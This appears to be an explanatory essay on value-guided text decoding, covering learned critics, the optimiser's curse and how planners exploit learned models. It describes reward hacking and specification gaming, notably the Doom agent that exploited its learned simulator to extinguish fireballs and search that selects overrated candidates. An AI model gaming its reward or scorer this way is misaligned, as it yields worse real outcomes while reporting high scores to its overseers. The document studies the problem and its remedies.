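# How planners exploit learned critics, and what this means for value-guided text generation

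## Planners, critics and value-guided decoding

Value-guided decoding is a method of generating text with two neural networks. The first, the base model, is an ordinary language model that proposes what to write next. The second, the critic, takes an unfinished text and scores how good the finished text is likely to be. A search procedure, the planner, uses these scores to choose which continuations to keep. An operator can change the goal by changing the critic, without retraining the base model.

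Value-guided decoding comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions for later reward, and it has inherited a fault. A critic's scores are statistical estimates, and some are too high. A planner that searches for high scores picks these overestimated options more often than random choice would. The planner exploits the critic when it prefers an option because the critic is wrong about it, and the result is worse than that of an option it passed over. Researchers who work on planning for robots and games met this problem before anyone steered text this way, and they have developed remedies. Anyone who builds such a text generator or decides whether to trust one needs to know whether those remedies still work on text.

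### States, actions and values

A robot has to carry a parcel across a warehouse before its battery runs out. Its state is everything that affects what happens next: its position, its remaining charge and whether it still holds the parcel. Its actions are to drive forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if the battery runs out first. To compare actions without trying them, the robot's software needs a transition model, which is a learned model that predicts the state that follows an action. From past runs, the model may have learned that the robot turns ten degrees too far on the wet floor near the loading bay.

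The planner could now simulate every journey and take the best one, but three possible actions at each of forty moves give about 10^19 journeys. A value function gives the reward expected from any state onward, under a stated way of driving. If the robot arrives in nine runs out of ten from the main corridor and in four out of ten from the far aisle, the values are 0.9 and 0.4. The planner can then look only a few moves ahead and use the value of each state it reaches. A critic is a value function fitted to data.

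In text generation, the state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the base model has written so far. An action adds a token (a word or part of one), a line of reasoning, or a block of several thousand tokens. The texts the base model could write form a tree, with the prompt at the root and finished texts at the leaves. A prefix is viable if it can still lead to a correct or good ending. The reward usually comes only at the leaves. For example, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, give every token a reward of zero until the marker that ends the text.

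Text generation is easier than the warehouse in one respect, because the planner doesn't have to learn what its actions do. Adding a token to a prefix gives the longer prefix. The exception is text that acts on something outside itself. For example, a program that searches the web can't be sure what its next query will return. In some cases, though, the outside system's response is exact. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) treats proof search in Lean as a reinforcement learning problem, where the state is the list of goals still to prove and the action is a proof command. Lean computes which goals remain after each command, so the transition is exact there too.

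### The objective and its solution

A planner that cared only for reward could drift into text that the base model would hardly ever write, and lose the fluency and knowledge that made the base model worth using. The standard objective therefore charges for distance. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of a finished text y, q(y) for the guided system's probability and r(y) for the reward. The planner should choose q to maximise

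E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) is the KL divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over texts drawn from q. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The constant β is the price of one nat in units of reward. The solution is

t(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: multiply the base model's probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale.

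Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this without calculus. Substituting t into the objective and rearranging shows that, for any q, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ t). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best q is t. Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

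For example, suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is right 20% of the time. The target distribution is then right 65% of the time at β = 0.5 and 93% of the time at β = 0.25.

### The exact value of a prefix

The formula for t concerns finished texts, and there are far too many of those to list. One could draw whole texts from the base model and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). The number of draws this takes grows with the largest ratio between target and base probabilities, and Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that the ratio can reach 2^H for a text of H tokens even when it never exceeds 2 for any single token. Steering token by token can thus be exponentially cheaper, given the right score for a prefix s. That score is

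V(s) = the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's own continuations of s.

The decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by V of the prefix that token would produce, rescales, and samples. The resulting texts follow the target distribution exactly, because V(s) is the average of V over the base model's next token, which makes V(s) the rescaling constant at s. Each token's new probability is therefore its old one times V(after)/V(before). When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole text, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is V of the prompt.

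Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give a small example that shows how much the definition matters. From prefix A, the base model ends with reward 6 half the time and −6 the other half. From prefix B, it always ends with reward 4. If the base model chooses A and B equally often and β = 1, then V(A) is about 202 and V(B) is about 55. Exact reweighting therefore chooses A 79% of the time, and from A it almost always reaches the ending with reward 6.

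Mudgal and colleagues instead use the average reward as the value and multiply the base probabilities by exp(value/β). This gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 4, so 98% of samples go to B. Their rule solves an objective defined separately for each token, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the one for whole texts. It values any prefix whose endings vary a lot in reward lower than the exact value does. The difference shrinks as β grows. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that β log V approaches the average reward at large β and the best achievable reward as β approaches zero. In the example, A overtakes B under the exact value once β falls below about 3.

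Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model at all, and they train a critic to predict the reward of the best possible ending. Their criticism of averages is fair if the goal is to find the single best text, but when sampling from t, the dependence on the base model is what makes the reweighting exact.

### Fitting a critic

V is an average over every possible ending, so nobody can compute it for real text. The usual approach is regression on completed samples. The base model finishes a text, a checker or reward model scores it, and every prefix of that text receives the same score as its training target. A network then learns to minimise the squared difference between its output and the target. One ending gives little information about a prefix, but the least-squares fit averages the scores over the endings of similar prefixes, and that average is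 the value. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the fit reaches V only with unlimited data and a network able to represent it. Neither condition holds in practice.

The idea goes back to *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would meet a yes-or-no goal, such as formal style. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's output gives the base model's distribution conditional on success. In one test, the system had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a ten-syllable line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. To rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, which left the tenth for "clear". It met all the conditions in 44% of cases, compared with none for the unguided base model and 21% for a fine-tuned one.

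Mudgal and colleagues extended the method from yes-or-no attributes to general rewards and called it controlled decoding. They trained one critic by regression on finished samples and another by matching the score of each prefix to the average score of its one-token extensions. The second approach can also learn from text that the base model did not write. On test data, the reward model identified which of two answers people had preferred 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the critics trained from it and 50% for guessing.

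A critic's value estimates also depend on which model finishes the text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut model-written solutions to about 45,000 mathematics problems at random points and had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model finish them, 56 times per problem. Their critic learned to predict whether the finished answer would be correct, incorrect or cut off for length. They then used it to guide the same model and two larger ones from the same family. Over four competitions, guided search beat a majority vote among unguided answers by 6.0 percentage points for the 1.5-billion model, 5.9 for the 7-billion model and 1.4 for the 14-billion model. On one of the four, guided search with the largest model scored seven points below the vote. The largest model may have gained less because the critic was trained on another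 model's completions, but the search budgets also differed.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a system that uses as its critic the value network left over from training a language model by reinforcement learning. Other systems retrain the critic on the texts their own search finds, as *Compile to Compress* (2026) does for Lean proofs.

### Value models, process reward models and whole-answer reward models

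Different kinds of scorer have similar names. A value model predicts how an unfinished text, or prefix, will turn out. A whole-answer reward model, also called an outcome reward model, scores finished texts. Developers typically train it on correct and incorrect answers or on pairs of answers that people have ranked. This training doesn't determine how the model scores prefixes, and Rashid and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, warn that those scores can be arbitrary. Some decoders still use whole-answer reward models to score prefixes.

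A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. The first learns from labels that estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer, usually by finishing the solution several times from each step. The second learns from labels that record whether the step itself is correct. Only the first kind is a value model. A valid step may make no progress towards the answer, for instance if it expands a product that the solver will later have to factorise again. A planner that rewards valid steps may therefore choose many steps that don't help solve the problem.

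Wang and colleagues compared several scorers as guides for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with a budget of 256 generations. Average accuracy was 45.7% with their value model, and 41.6% and 40.2% with two published process reward models. Those two were trained on other data, which may explain part of the difference. For a better-controlled comparison, the team trained a ranking-style reward model on its own dataset. Accuracy with that model was 42.3%, so the training target seems to matter, but only by a few points.

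### Three ways to use the scores

Token reweighting is the method used in the exact-value argument. At each step, it scores each candidate next token with the critic, combines the score with the base model's probability for that token, and samples from the result. It gives the finest control over the text but calls the critic most often. Yang and Klein reduced the computation by scoring only the 200 most likely tokens. Rashid and colleagues built a critic that scores the whole vocabulary in one call, which cut the average time per summary from 19.4 seconds to 3 seconds.

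Choosing among blocks is coarser. The base model writes several continuations, each a sentence or a few thousand tokens long, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest score and continues from it. If the block is the whole answer, this is best-of-N. In a test by Mudgal and colleagues where the reward was the length of the reply, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-N with 50 complete replies. Always taking the top block does not sample from t, but a small change brings it close. *Q-Probe* (2024) proves that if the decoder instead picks a candidate at random with weight exp(score/β), the choice approaches the base model's distribution times that factor as the number of candidates grows.

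Beam search and tree search keep several prefixes at once. In Wang and colleagues' version with a budget of 64 and a width of 2, the decoder holds 32 partial answers, extends each in two ways, and keeps the better extensions. It then chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the critic's scores, which they found worked much better than choosing the answer with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search can also return to branches it had neglected. It follows promising branches down the tree, adds new prefixes at the bottom, and passes their scores back up, which may change the branch it follows next. Rohatgi and colleagues caution that such searches maximise a score made for sampling, and they construct a case in which maximising even the exact V earns less reward than sampling with it.

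### Where people use it in 2026

Formal mathematics is the most natural setting for value-guided search, because Lean can check whether a finished proof is correct. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover for olympiad-level problems that uses Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function. *Reap* (2026) describes a much smaller prover of this kind, with 1.7 billion parameters, that proves 79.9% of a standard set of competition problems within 32 attempts. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that this is no longer the strongest approach, because two systems that write proofs as plain text reach 88.1% and 99.6% on the same benchmark. They consider it an open question which approach performs better with equal compute.

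*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender on the video platform Kuaishou that generates each item as a short string of codes. During beam search, it ranks candidate codes by log-probability plus reward/β, so the platform can give more weight to gifts and less to clicks without retraining the generator.

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) uses a critic to steer an agent that searches company documents. At every step, the agent drafts two continuations and follows the one the critic scores higher. With 17 of these runs, accuracy on a hard search benchmark rose from 59.6% to 70.4%. Another version of the agent, without a critic, improved from 58.5% to 69.5% by running 20 times and then reading over its own answers. The two versions were trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows why guided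 search has to beat the baseline of repeated sampling, which means drawing several complete answers without a critic.

### Sixteen candidates, ten steps

The later arguments use the example of a base model that solves a mathematics problem in ten steps. The model writes 16 candidates for each step, and a single critic estimates the probability that the base model would reach a correct answer from each candidate. The decoder keeps only the candidate with the highest estimate. In total, the base model writes 160 candidate steps, as much text as 16 complete answers from repeated sampling, and the critic scores all 160.

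Each score is the true probability plus an error, and the decoder has access only to the sum. Suppose that at the third step one candidate has a true probability of 0.60 and a score of 0.58, and another has a true probability of 0.45 and a score of 0.63. The decoder picks the second, and all 16 candidates for the fourth step continue from it.

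## How model-based reinforcement learning found that planners exploit learned models

The decoder in the ten-step example chose a candidate with a true probability of 0.45 and a score of 0.63, which was 0.18 too high. When a planner takes the highest of 16 scores, errors of this size are regular even with a fairly accurate critic. Researchers in reinforcement learning and decision analysis worked out why, and people who trained simulated robots and game-playing agents discovered the harm it does.

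### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose all 16 candidates have the same true probability, and the critic's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If the planner picks a candidate at random, that candidate's score is right on average. If it picks the candidate with the highest score, that score is about 0.18 too high on average, because the largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations. The bias grows to 0.25 with 100 candidates and 0.32 with 1,000. Halving the critic's errors halves the bias, and cutting the number of candidates from 16 to about three has the same effect.

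The errors may not be independent. Sixteen continuations of one prefix share most of their text, so a critic that overrates the prefix probably overrates all of them. A shared error shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which continuation scores highest. If it makes up three quarters of the error variance, the bias from picking the highest-scoring continuation falls from 0.18 to 0.09.

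Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the client will be disappointed on average, because the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the paper: three options are all worth zero, the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then change the ranking less often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced faulty simulation results for cases where the true values differ, but the disappointment still shrank as the values moved apart.

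A planner loses nothing by picking an overrated candidate if all the candidates are equally good. If their true probabilities also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner of 16 scores 0.25 above the average candidate. Half of that lead is real, so the winner is about 0.12 better than average, compared with 0.18 if the critic were perfect. Choosing by noisy scores is still far better than choosing at random, and drawing more candidates would help further, though by less than the scores suggest. So the optimiser's curse explains why results fall short of their scores, but it doesn't by itself explain why more search could make the results worse.

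Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. In the example, it halves the winner's lead and removes the bias, but the same candidate still wins because all 16 scores are equally noisy and the correction keeps their order. The correction can change the choice only if the critic's scores are noisier for some candidates than for others.

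### When inflated estimates become training targets

Thirteen years earlier, Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same effect inside a learning algorithm, where it does more damage. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. After every move, it updates the value of the action taken, using the reward received plus the value of the best next action. It multiplies that next value by a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm has to judge which action is best from its own current estimates, so each update takes a maximum over noisy numbers. If n actions are equally good and the errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the update is too high on average by

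γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, the expected overestimate is two thirds of ε before discounting. The update for the previous state then uses the inflated value, and the error spreads back along the path in the same way.

Thrun and Schwartz tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.98, it failed to learn. With one kind of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be higher than 1, the reward for reaching the goal. They also calculated that, in a worst case with five actions and a path of 60 moves, Q-learning should be expected to fail unless the error bound ε is below about 0.0094, less than 1% of the final reward.

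They expected the effect to be strong in navigation, where many moves lead to about equally good places, and weak in games, where few moves are good. A text generator that chooses among 16 wordings of the same step is more like the navigation case.

Most critics for text avoid the feedback loop, however, because developers fit them to the scores of finished texts. These targets don't involve a maximum, so the critic's errors aren't systematically biased upward until a planner chooses among its scores. A critic that predicts the best possible ending, as Rashid and colleagues recommend, reintroduces the maximum if its targets come from its own estimates.

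### An agent trained inside a learned game

Unlike Q-learning, which works without a transition model, a planner that uses one can exploit false predictions of what will happen as well as false values. The best-known example is from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent for a scenario of the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

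Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, the transition model, learned to predict a probability distribution for the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely in the game as simulated by the transition model, using an evolutionary method. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes this method in detail. Each generation had 64 controllers, and each controller's fitness was its average score over 16 games. This amounts to planning in advance. The search compares whole policies, which are rules for choosing an action in any state, rather than single moves.

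In early experiments, the search found a policy that exploited the simulation. In some simulated games, the agent's movements kept the monsters from ever firing, and when a fireball began to form, its movements extinguished the fireball. This can't happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. First, the policy visits states unlike those in the training data, where the transition model is wrong. Second, the controller received the transition model's internal state as an input, which they compare to having access to a game engine's memory.

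As a remedy, they made the simulation less predictable. It draws each next frame at random from the predicted distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game. The table gives the average survival time and its standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
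|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

Choosing the temperature by the simulated score would have meant picking 0.10, which gave the worst result in the real game. At 1.15, the agent survived longer in the game than in the simulation and beat the best published score of 820. Higher temperatures eventually make the simulation too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore tune the temperature, which requires test runs in the real game.

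The result at temperature 0.10 is weaker evidence of exploitation than the extinguished fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at this temperature the simulated monsters fail to shoot whatever the agent does. This fault in the simulation gives almost any policy a near-perfect score, so the search has no basis for choosing among them, and the controller it produces does about as well in the actual game as random play. With the extinguished fireballs, the high score depended on particular movements that the search had found.

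### Where the training data runs out

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, studied the same fault in simulated robots that swim, hop and run. Their basic procedure, standard at the time, was to collect some real experience, fit a transition model to it, improve the policy inside that model until the predicted performance stopped rising, and then collect new experience with the improved policy. This was very unstable on the harder tasks. They found that the policies exploited regions where the model had too little data, because its errors there could raise their predicted performance.

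The usual safeguards against overfitting don't solve this. Accurate predictions on held-out data show only that the transition model is accurate for situations like those in the data. As Kurutach and colleagues point out, the search for a better policy leads to situations where data is scarce. Stopping the search early, when predicted performance levelled off, helped only a little, because the prediction came from the same faulty transition model.

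Differences in error size also explain how more search can make the result worse. Suppose half of the candidates are familiar, with a true value of 0.5 and critic errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other half are unfamiliar, with a true value of 0.4 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors average zero in both groups.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
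|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

With 16 candidates, an unfamiliar one wins about 82% of the time, and with 100, an unfamiliar one almost always wins. The planner therefore chooses from the worse group because the critic's scores are less reliable there. This is called over-optimisation, where the chosen candidate's score keeps rising while its true value falls.

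Kurutach and colleagues observed the same pattern in their swimming robot. With a single transition model, predicted performance had risen by the end of each round of policy improvement, while real performance had fallen. To counter this, they trained several transition models on the same data and switched between them at random during simulation.

### Comparing predicted with realised return

Both teams detected the problem by comparing a policy's predicted and realised returns, a test that later work also uses. They ran the policy in the transition model and added up the predicted rewards to get the predicted return, then ran it in the real environment and added up the actual rewards to get the realised return. If the predicted return is well above the realised one, and the gap grows as the search continues, the policy is probably exploiting the transition model. The equivalent test for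 a critic compares its score for a state with the average reward the system collects from that state onward.

Theory can also limit the gap, but the limit is too loose to replace the measurement. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove that the real return is at least the predicted return minus

C = 2γ · r_max · (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 · r_max · ε_π/(1 − γ)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, ε_m is the transition model's error on the kind of data it learned from, and ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Both ε_m and ε_π are distances between probability distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the predicted return rises by more than C, the real return is certain to rise too. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a largest reward of 1, a transition model error of 0.01 and an unchanged policy, C is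 198, although no policy can earn a return above 100. Janner and colleagues call this kind of analysis overly pessimistic. When they measured the transition model's error, it rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when the model had more data to learn from.

To interpret the gap between the selected candidate's score and its true value, one also has to measure the gap for candidates chosen at random. Suppose a critic scores every candidate 0.20 too low, with random errors of 0.1 on top. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates will then score only about 0.02 below its true value, so the critic will look almost perfectly calibrated even though selection has added 0.18 to the winner's score. A small gap also doesn't rule out that the planner passed over a better candidate.

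A gap isn't always a reason to stop the search. Kurutach and colleagues compared rules for when to end each round of policy improvement, and checking the policy's real performance wasn't the best of them. They concluded that this rule was too cautious, because the policy explored too little and the transition model got poor training data. The gap matters more when a system is about to be released, because there is no later round in which to correct the error.

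### Two planners that showed little exploitation

Janner and colleagues expected to find exploitation when they made this comparison for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but the trained policy's predicted and realised returns were highly correlated. They think this is because their method simulates only a few steps at a time, starting from states the robot has really visited, so the policy has little opportunity to benefit from errors that build up. Errors did build up when the team replayed a 450-step hopping sequence in the transition model 1,000 times. The predictions became more uncertain as the sequence went on and lost the regular rhythm of the hops.

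A high correlation is weak evidence by itself, since two running totals of reward will rise together even if one is much too high. The team also found that the predicted return tended to be lower than the realised return across all their tasks, which is more convincing. But their method also used several transition models at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the short simulations helped.

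More recently, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found small differences between predicted and realised returns in *Dream-MPC*. Their planner starts with five action sequences proposed by a policy network. It adjusts each one slightly in the direction that raises the predicted return, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again from the new state. They tested three separately trained agents for ten episodes each on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. This version of the planner had no penalty for uncertainty, so a penalty can't explain the result. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the planner looked ahead over a short enough stretch to keep the differences small, and that planning again at every step may compensate for errors.

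The amount of search may also matter. This planner evaluated its transition model 75 times per move, while two older planners in the same study did so 120,000 times. If errors are normally distributed, the best of five candidates is overestimated by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the best of 1,000 by 3.24. These figures leave out some search added by adjusting the actions. The agent also did poorly on this task, averaging a return of 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the test covers a planner that rarely reached high-reward states. Spieler and Behnke caution that transition models for other tasks may be less accurate.

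### What recent systems do

The failures of 1993 and 2018 are dated in one respect, because current systems, unlike Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, rarely depend on a fixed set of random experience. TD-MPC2, one of the systems Spieler and Behnke build on, keeps retraining its transition model and critics on data from its own planner's actions. At each move, it tests 512 three-step action sequences in each of six rounds and uses a critic to estimate the reward from later steps. Dreamer, another of these systems, trains a policy inside a learned simulation, and the policy then normally acts without search.

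Researchers increasingly train agents in simulators that are themselves neural networks, which creates new opportunities for exploitation. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this trend in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions, including the Doom agent. They write that the blind spots of such a simulator "effectively become new laws of physics" for the agent.

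The evidence on critics is less reassuring than the results for Hopper and Acrobot, and it matters more for text, where the planner rarely needs a transition model. Spieler and Behnke cite earlier work from 2026 which found that TD-MPC2's critics overestimate value, especially on tasks with many joints to control. When they checked this on a simulated running dog with 38 controls, the critics' estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end, and the gap was smaller than the earlier work had reported. In tests of a related system, BMPC, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns, with a rank correlation between −0.59 and −0.74 depending on whether and how the system planned. This doesn't show that the errors caused the low returns, since an episode that goes wrong may also take the robot into states the critic has rarely seen.

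The cited explanation for the overestimates is that the planner chooses the robot's actions, and so determines what data the critics learn from, but the critics estimate how well the policy network would do acting alone. BMPC reduces this mismatch by training the policy network to imitate the planner, and its critics made smaller errors.

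## What changes when the planner writes text

Robots and game-playing agents often plan with two learned parts, a transition model and a critic, and either can be wrong. A decoder that writes plain text needs no learned transition model because the result of each action is known, even when the action is a whole response, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) sets out. Any error must therefore come from the critic or the reward. Some remedies from reinforcement learning no longer serve a purpose here, depending on which error they were meant to correct.

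### The two settings part by part

| | Robot with a learned simulation | Plain text | Agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of an action | Uncertain; a transition model predicts it | Exact | Exact for the text, uncertain for the tool's reply |
| Reward | Often a known formula, paid at every step | A checker's verdict or a learned score, usually at the end | As for text, plus any side effects |
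| Critic's training targets | Usually rewards plus the critic's own later estimates | Usually the scores of finished texts | Usually the outcomes of finished runs |
| Proposals | Random action sequences or a policy network's suggestions | Samples from the base model | Samples from the base model |
| Trying an option for real | Slow, and may damage the robot | Finish the text, then discard it | Cheap only if the action can be undone |

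*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) notes that the reward for text may come from a rule or a neural classifier. With an exact rule, such as Lean's check of a proof, only the critic can be wrong. A learned reward model adds a second source of error. If it overrates long answers, a critic that predicted its scores perfectly would steer the decoder towards long answers, and comparing the critic with the reward model would not reveal the problem.

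The biggest change is how easily the planner can try an option. A language model can be given any prefix and sampled from again, whereas most simulators for reinforcement learning can restart only from the beginning of an episode. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this to train language models on mathematics problems without a critic. The language model wrote nine continuations from each reasoning step, a program checked the final answers, and the share of correct answers served as the step's value. Of two language models trained this way, one matched the best accuracy of the usual critic-based method in about a third of the time, and the other in about two thirds.

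The team also tested the critic that their method replaced. They estimated the true value of each step from 256 continuations and compared it with the critic's prediction. Even late in training, only about 65% of predictions fell within 0.05 of that estimate. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the critic did little better than chance for most of training. It still explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, the standard measure of fit. A critic can probably score that high by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help a planner choose between continuations of the same prefix.

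This critic was built to train a language model, so one built to guide a search may do better. Most steps also barely changed the chance of success, so picking the wrong one of five may often have lowered that chance only slightly. But the weakness persists, and *TPPO* (2026) still describes critics that have difficulty tracking how the value changes along a text.

Sampling continuations takes too much computation to replace the critic everywhere. In the ten-step example, nine continuations for each of the 160 candidates would require generating as much text as about 650 complete answers, compared with 16 for the candidates themselves. The estimates would also be noisy. If the true probability is 0.5, the share of correct answers among nine has a standard deviation of 0.17, which is more than the 0.1 assumed for the critic earlier. More samples would shrink this error, but not the critic's.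 The method also needs a way to check the final answer, and users' questions, unlike training problems, usually don't come with an answer key.

Even when the base model proposes every candidate, the search can produce a text that the critic's training data would almost never contain. Keeping the best of 16 candidates can make a particular step up to 16 times as likely as it was under the base model. Over ten steps, that factor can reach 16^10, or about a trillion, even though each step may look ordinary.

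### Agents whose text has effects

The planner needs a transition model again when the text is a command to a computer or a message to a person, because the reply depends on the state of something outside the text. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that this state may be too large to fit in a prompt, so a language model that predicts the reply may lack the facts that determine it.

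*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured such predictions on tasks in a computer terminal. An agent that explicitly predicted the terminal's response before running a command was right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after further training on prediction. If errors were independent, five predictions in a row would all be right 17% of the time before that training and 29% after it. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, found the same kind of decline in language models tested on computer use. The models identified the next state well, but their performance fell rapidly when they had to plan a full procedure.

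Predicting what other people will do is harder than predicting the effects of rules. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players' orders take effect at once. An agent drafted several possible moves, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the best. When the language model had every player's orders, the agent gained more territory as the number of candidates rose. Without that information, the extra candidates barely helped.

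The alternative is to take the action and observe the result. This is safe for an agent that searches a document collection, because a wasted query changes nothing, but not for one that sends emails. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which language models chose the right action far more often when given the true outcome of each candidate, although simulating the outcomes with a prompted language model could be worse than not simulating at all. Remedies for faulty transition models therefore still matter for these agents, but only for the steps that act on the outside world.

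### Is exploiting a transition model the same as hacking a reward?

If the two were one problem, a remedy for the first should also work on the second, and the difference between robots and text would matter less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares them formally. Write J_T(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π when the transitions follow T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

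J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In words, the two policies rank in opposite orders under the two transition models. If T is the real environment and T′ the learned one, a planner that uses T′ will prefer the worse policy of the pair. Skalse and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking the same way, except that the transitions stay fixed and the reward function changes.

The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking. The proof uses visit counts. F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s in the real environment, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of all its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Given an exploiting pair, define a new reward

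R′ = F^π′ − F^π

π scores higher than π′ under the original reward. Under R′, π′ scores higher than π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is always positive. The ranking therefore reverses even with no error in the transitions.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot can take the main corridor, which works, or a shortcut across the wet floor, where it gets stuck. A transition model that leaves out the wet floor makes the shortcut look faster. The restated version keeps the wet floor but changes the reward, so that the robot earns points for every moment it is stuck and loses points for every moment in the corridor. This reproduces the wrong ranking of the two routes and little else. Someone would have to find the exploiting pair before they could write down this reward, so the proof doesn't show that a remedy for one problem works for the other.

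The converse is false, as an example with two actions shows. One reward function gives 1 whenever the agent takes the first action, and the other gives 1 whenever it takes the second. A policy that always takes the first action ranks above one that always takes the second under the first reward function, and below it under the second, so this is reward hacking. But each policy's reward depends only on its own actions, so an error in the transition model can't change either policy's value or reverse their order.

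In plain text generation, as in this counterexample, the planner can go wrong even though every transition is exact. When a decoder selects texts by their scores, the critic acts as the second reward function, as it did when it ranked the worse candidate first in the ten-step example. A remedy that relies on detecting doubtful transitions would not help, because there would be none to detect.

### What the inevitability theorem leaves open

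The paper's main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable on large sets of policies. Two transition models are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless either model is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies alike). An open set here means some policy together with every policy that differs from it only by slight changes in its action probabilities.

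The proof is based on how both values change as the action probabilities change. If a small change raises one value and lowers the other, steps in that direction and its opposite give an exploiting pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, both values always rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the two transition models must rank all policies alike. The result still holds if the set contains only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. The same argument applies to reward functions.

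The theorem establishes that an exploiting pair exists, but not how much harm the pair could do or how likely a planner is to come across it. Its yes-or-no definition treats a reversal between policies with true values of 0.600 and 0.599 the same as one that would ruin the system. The paper describes this definition as restrictive, and a version that ignores small reversals gives a limit on how far ahead planning is safe.

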